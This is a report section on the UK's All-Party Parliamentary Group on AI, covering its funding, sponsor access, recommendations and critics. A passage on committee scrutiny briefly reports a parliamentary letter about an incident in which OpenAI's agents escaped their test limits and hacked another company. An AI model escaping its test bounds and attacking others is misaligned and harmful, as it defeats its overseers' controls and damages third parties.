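The argument against outside secretariats is that, even without bribery, whoever pays for one may gain familiarity with MPs and some control over the group's agenda. The secretariat deals with the same MPs month after month, helps to find topics and speakers, and often drafts the reports. Registration adds prestige, because a registered group may call its activities "parliamentary", use a portcullis badge and book rooms on the parliamentary estate. As a result, the public can mistake a company's opinion for a finding of Parliament.

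In its *Submission to the Standards Committee Inquiry into All Party Parliamentary Groups*, the anti-corruption charity Transparency International UK called outside support for APPGs "a corruption risk". It argued that organisations could use their access to MPs and parliamentary rooms to impress clients, and that many people outside Westminster would miss the difference between an APPG and a formal committee. In the Committee on Standards' *Oral evidence* (2021), the charity's Alex Runswick called the groups "a particularly weak link" in the regulation of lobbying, but also called them valuable and did not want to scrap them.

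The Committee on Standards largely agreed. It began an inquiry in October 2020 and warned in its first report, in April 2022, that APPGs could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies in effect buying access and influence. It also warned that a group could "all too easily become a parliamentary front for an external commercial entity", a line IFC Review quoted in *UK informal groups of MPs given 20m from external organisations since 2019*. In its final report, in April 2023, the committee stood by these conclusions and found that the risk arose mainly in groups that accept outside money or services, as APPG AI does.

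The best-documented example of the pattern critics describe comes from the fuel industry. According to openDemocracy's *Calls for lobbying crackdown after we expose £13m 'backdoor' to MPs*, the bioethanol company Ensus paid for a 2019 report by the APPG for British Bioethanol. Ensus staff helped to research and write the report, which quoted the company's commercial director. The group pressed ministers to introduce E10, a petrol containing more ethanol, and Ensus stood to gain from the change. The government did introduce E10, though ministers may have had other reasons for the decision.

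The charity mySociety makes a similar point in WhoFundsThem, its project on the financial interests of MPs and APPGs. It says paid membership schemes can spread a group's costs fairly but "can also look a lot like cash for access". Its example is the events group, which offered organisations membership for £1,500 plus VAT and promised a chance to "influence policy decisions". APPG AI's leaflet for its £250 membership uses much the same sales language.

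The Labour MP Jon Trickett (2023) argued in *Asymmetry of power and access to parliament is eating our body politic* that the new rules for APPGs did too little about commercial dominance of politics. On this view, full disclosure of who pays would still leave companies with better access than people who cannot pay.

### Whether critics name APPG AI

Searches found no published criticism of APPG AI's own funding. The Committee on Standards and Transparency International UK examined APPGs in general, and Transparency International UK's example of a heavily funded group was the APPG on the fourth industrial revolution, which received £134,812 in the year to October 2019. Overton (2026) investigated the defence industry in *How UK arms companies fund parliamentary groups*. The *Guardian* article that led the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists to question the Big Innovation Centre comes closest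 to direct criticism, but it was about the blockchain group.

Other critics have written about AI lobbying outside APPG AI. The journalist Solomon Hughes, in *Artificial intelligence, artificial support*, criticised an "AI parliamentary scheme" that the think tank Demos ran with money from Google. In April 2025 six MPs stayed overnight at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, with hospitality and travel worth £400 to £600 each. Dawn Butler, a vice-chair of APPG AI, sponsored the scheme but did not go. Two of the six who went, Peter Fortune and Damian Hinds, were on APPG AI's membership list by June 2026.

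Despite this overlap, Google's scheme is not grounds for criticising APPG AI, which has never listed Google as a sponsor. But few journalists may have looked at the group, so the lack of criticism naming it does not show that it has done nothing wrong.

### The defence

Natascha Engel, a former Labour MP who had just become chief executive of Policy Connect, argued in the Committee on Standards' *Oral evidence* (2022) that MPs have little time to run APPGs themselves. APPGs lack the clerks and specialist staff that select committees have, and Engel said that if MPs had to do all the administration, "that is pretty much all they would do".

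The Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin accepted that outside support made groups more effective, but asked Engel why Policy Connect's funding was not cash for access. Engel replied that anyone could attend the groups' meetings, that MPs controlled the agenda and the reports, and that funders had to sign a code accepting this. Some funders paid £175 a year and others much more. Asked whether those who paid more were more involved, Engel said "They can be", depending on how much engagement they wanted, but denied that access came in tiers.

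Engel's answer only partly settles Jenkin's question, because a funder can get more contact without a formal tier. Engel also said that Policy Connect publishes the band each funder's payment falls into, which is one way a secretariat could reassure the public. If APPG AI published the same information, readers could see whether one company dominated its funding, which they cannot tell from the Register.

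The Committee on Standards decided against banning outside secretariats. It acknowledged that they could give valuable help, found little support in either House for restricting them, and proposed banning only those that foreign governments provide or fund. The government had also opposed a general ban. The Leader of the House said in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Leader of the House*, that APPGs gave access to people and organisations who might otherwise be excluded. Chris Bryant, the committee's chair at the time, gave the example of his own group on brain injury in *MPs should run a mile from groups controlled by lobbyists*. The group had based its recommendations on meetings with patients, families and practitioners.

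APPG AI can fairly claim some of these benefits. Its funders in 2024–25 included two universities, the British Standards Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and its board now includes the Future of Life Institute. But the board has no trade union or consumer group, so the argument about excluded voices applies less to APPG AI than to Bryant's group.

Disclosure is another part of the defence, and APPG AI's record on it is mixed. The group publishes its list of parliamentary members, whereas 94 of the 236 groups that mySociety asked for theirs did not reply. But APPG AI's 2026 Register entry does not name the payers. Jenkin told the committee about resigning as chair of another group, after disclosure rules came in, because its supporters would not reveal their donors. The missing names do not prove a similar refusal at APPG AI, but they weaken the argument that the public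 can judge the payments for itself.

Parliamentarians also chair APPG AI's meetings, so they control the discussion, though not all of the preparation. Lord Clement-Jones, the co-chair, knows the wider problem well from serving as one of the seven members of the Speakers' Working Group on All-Party Groups (2012).

The Big Innovation Centre says that it and its APPGs "have always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines". But most critics argue that the rules allow too much, not that the centre or its groups broke them. The group's officers do not appear to have replied to this criticism of the rules, perhaps because nobody has put it to them publicly.

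### The group's recommendations on regulation

If sponsors controlled APPG AI's conclusions, its reports should avoid proposals that sponsors dislike. The group's response to the government's AI white paper of March 2023 is a useful test. The white paper proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness. APPG AI's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) followed an evidence meeting with six speakers. Only one, Sulabh Soral of Deloitte, came from an organisation on the group's list of sponsors. The others came from the trade body techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the consultancy Accenture, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI company Satalia.

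The resulting brief made six recommendations to policymakers:

- vary regulation according to the context and risk of each use of AI;
- turn the five principles into practical guidelines and "enforceable laws";
- introduce robust regulation in response to the rapid commercialisation of AI;
- lead work to align rules and standards internationally;
- give regulators enough money and resources;
- involve academia, civil society and industry in making policy.

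Soral supported the white paper's "pro-innovation" approach and thought Britain already had the strong regulators and legal framework it needed. The group's calls for enforceable laws and better-funded regulators therefore went further than Deloitte's evidence. They may also have gone further than many of the group's followers wanted. In an online survey before the meeting, just over half of respondents agreed that the white paper struck the right balance, although the percentages could have come from as few as 28 people.

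The conflict with Deloitte was limited, because Soral also wanted regulation to depend on context and international rules to converge, and the recommendations include both ideas. Stricter law would not necessarily hurt the sponsors either, since law firms and consultancies can sell advice on compliance and the British Standards Institution writes standards. A brief that favours regulation is good evidence against control by companies that want none, but weaker evidence against influence by companies that earn money from it.

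The brief summarised some of the toughest proposals made at the meeting, but the six recommendations do not include them in specific form. David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, wanted the law to intervene more strongly against large technology companies that control data and computing power. Fran Bennett, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, wanted regulators to have the authority to make companies disclose how their systems work, and a way to divide legal liability between the developers and users of AI.

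The Centre's project manager was the meeting's rapporteur, so the secretariat could have shaped the list. But the sponsors' interests do not easily explain the omissions. None of the sponsors was a leading AI developer, and companies that use other firms' models could benefit if developers bore more of the liability. A simpler explanation is that the list favoured points that several speakers made, such as funding for regulators.

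The Joint Committee on Human Rights later raised the liability issue as well. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. That committee has official status, and the government has two months to respond to its report.

### Access to a minister and influence on the agenda

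The evidence that sponsors gain access is clearer than the evidence that they influence conclusions. On 26 February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, the minister for technology and the digital economy, met the group in a Commons committee room to discuss the government's response to its white paper consultation. According to APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), the officers, parliamentary members and Advisory Board debated the response and raised questions. The 2023–24 programme reserved Advisory Board seats for sponsors, so sponsorship gave an organisation a way to join a discussion with the minister.

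Stephen Metcalfe chaired that meeting, and other parliamentarians were there, so it was not private lobbying. But it fell short of the standard Engel had described to the Committee on Standards, under which funders got no direct access to ministers. The meeting cannot have shaped the government's response, which had already come out on 6 February, and that government left office in July.

Sponsors can benefit from attending even if they change nobody's mind. The law firm CMS published *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) four days after its representatives attended the January 2026 evidence meeting. This is ordinary marketing, but it is also a mild example of Transparency International UK's point about impressing clients.

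Influence over topics would be harder to detect than a slanted recommendation. For its March 2026 session on AI growth zones, APPG AI planned to ask what "regulatory flexibilities" the zones should have and how public procurement, including by the NHS, could stimulate the adoption of AI. The zones are areas where the government wants to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. The questions presuppose that faster adoption is desirable, which suits board members who sell technology to the public sector. But faster adoption is also government policy, and the same programme included questions about regional inequality and public trust.

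Two months later, the group held a session on Britain's dependence on foreign AI companies. The programme had a heading on "US Domination of the AI Ecosystem" and included questions about whether British regulation was too vague and what Britain could learn from the EU's stricter AI Act. Meta and the University of Sheffield both had seats on the board at the time. Sheffield's Susan Oman was one of the witnesses. According to the university's account, *Dr Susan Oman gives evidence on AI sovereignty*, she criticised public spending on "sovereign" AI that ends up with Silicon Valley companies, and training courses that rely heavily on American providers. Meta had little reason to welcome that argument, though British technology companies might.

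The co-chairs have also backed measures that could make business harder for some of the paying companies. Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill to require impact assessments and more transparency when public authorities use algorithms. Allison Gardner wrote a foreword to a 2026 report by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and backed its call to regulate AI in the public sector. The campaigners' announcement, *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, describes current use of such systems as opaque and "for the benefit of Big Tech". Capgemini and Cognizant, whose heads of public sector sit on APPG AI's board, would probably have to meet stricter requirements under either proposal.

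### APPG AI's share of Parliament's debate

Research for this report found no minister, parliamentary debate or bill citing one of APPG AI's reports, though a systematic search of Hansard might find some. Select committees' work on AI is easier to trace. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists eleven witnesses for the afternoon of 13 October 2026. The first panel included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next, followed by the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior officials.

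Because the committee heard from the former employees first, it was able to put their evidence straight to the companies. After the session the chair, Liam Byrne, said that Parliament could not allow AI companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry will stay open and track what happens to its recommendations.

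The two forums involve Meta in different ways. One Meta executive sits on a board that advises on APPG AI's programme, while another answered MPs' questions in public at the select committee, directly after critics of the industry had spoken.

Byrne is also listed as a member of APPG AI, as is Dan Aldridge, who sat with him on the committee's earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee questioned three ministers for that inquiry in July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Membership of APPG AI evidently did not stop Byrne from criticising AI companies. But this is a weak test of payers' influence, because none of the four companies at the October hearing has appeared on APPG AI's lists of payers.

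Other committees have also questioned the government about AI. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company. She also asked how the chair of a public research agency could keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. When Byrne wrote about AI regulation on 16 September, the minister, Narayan (2026), replied within a week and agreed to meet Byrne's committee.

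Companies can also go directly to ministers. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) reports that the annual number of meetings and other contacts about AI with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament grew eleven-fold in three years, from 42 in 2022. A large company with this access needs an APPG less than a small company or a university does.

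APPG AI may still matter more than its formal status suggests, because its members use what they learn there in their other work. Metcalfe, then its co-chair, also took part in the Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into AI and declared the APPG role at a hearing. An MP could hear an idea at an evidence meeting and later raise it as a committee question, with no record of where it came from.

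### Research on the effects of APPG funding

No study appears to measure how APPG funding affects what parliamentarians say or do. The closest research is on MPs' second jobs. According to mySociety, the political scientist Simon Weschle found that MPs with second jobs, especially in knowledge-based industries, asked more parliamentary questions, particularly about departments' internal policies and projects. This finding does not apply directly to APPG AI, because its funders pay for a secretariat, whereas a second job pays the MP personally.

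A study could track how members' questions and speeches on AI changed after they joined APPG AI, and compare them with those of similar MPs who never joined. mySociety's new dataset of APPG memberships would help identify both groups. But MPs usually join a group because its subject already interests them, and the average MP belongs to about ten, so it would be hard to separate APPG AI's effect from members' existing interests and other influences. Isolating the effect of the money would be even harder without knowing how much each organisation paid.
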